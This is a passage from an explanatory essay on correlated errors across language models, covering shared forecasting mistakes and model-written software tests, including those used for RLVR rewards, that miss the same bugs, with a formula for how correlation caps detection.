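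*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and listed shared web text, similar human-feedback training and similar architectures as possible causes. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because two models that both give an event a sensible 70 per cent chance have the same error if it doesn't happen.

Shared data therefore explains the overlap in mistakes between different companies' models at least as well as negative signals do. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train pairs of models on the same data, with and without negative signals, and compare how much their mistakes overlap at equal accuracy.

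### Tests that miss the same bugs

Developers also use models to write software tests, including tests that determine which programs earn a reward during RLVR. If the tests all check for the same kind of error, a program with a different error can pass every one. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20 per cent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 per cent of the solutions to hard ones.

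Adding tests helps less when they are correlated, for the same reason that adding judges does. By the formula for the effective number, the chance of catching a faulty program approaches about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

as the number of tests grows, where p is the chance that a single test catches it. With p = 0.2, 20 independent tests would catch the program 99 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of tests gets beyond about 89 per cent, and with 0.3 the limit is about 52 per cent.

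Ma and colleagues asked models for 50 tests per problem and ran them on wrong solutions that people had submitted. The tests caught every wrong solution on only 11 per cent of problems from one programming site. Random inputs, with expected outputs from a correct program, did so on 23 per cent. The models' programs also passed the models' own tests more easily than official ones, which suggests that a model's tests miss the same kinds of mistakes that its programs make. Mistakes in model-written code were tightly clustered and less varied than human mistakes.

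The proposed remedy gives the model correct and incorrect human solutions to study before it designs the tests. Across the whole benchmark, the resulting tests caught 91 per cent of wrong solutions, but they caught every wrong solution on only 33 per cent of problems. The experiments didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, so they don't show whether post-training narrowed the tests. Random inputs also reached a plateau, so some of the correlation comes from the problems themselves.

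Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is a poor measure of whether tests are varied enough. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found similar coverage for model-written and human-written tests of real Python programs, but large differences in the faults they detected. It recommends mutation testing, in which developers add small bugs to a program and count how many the tests detect.
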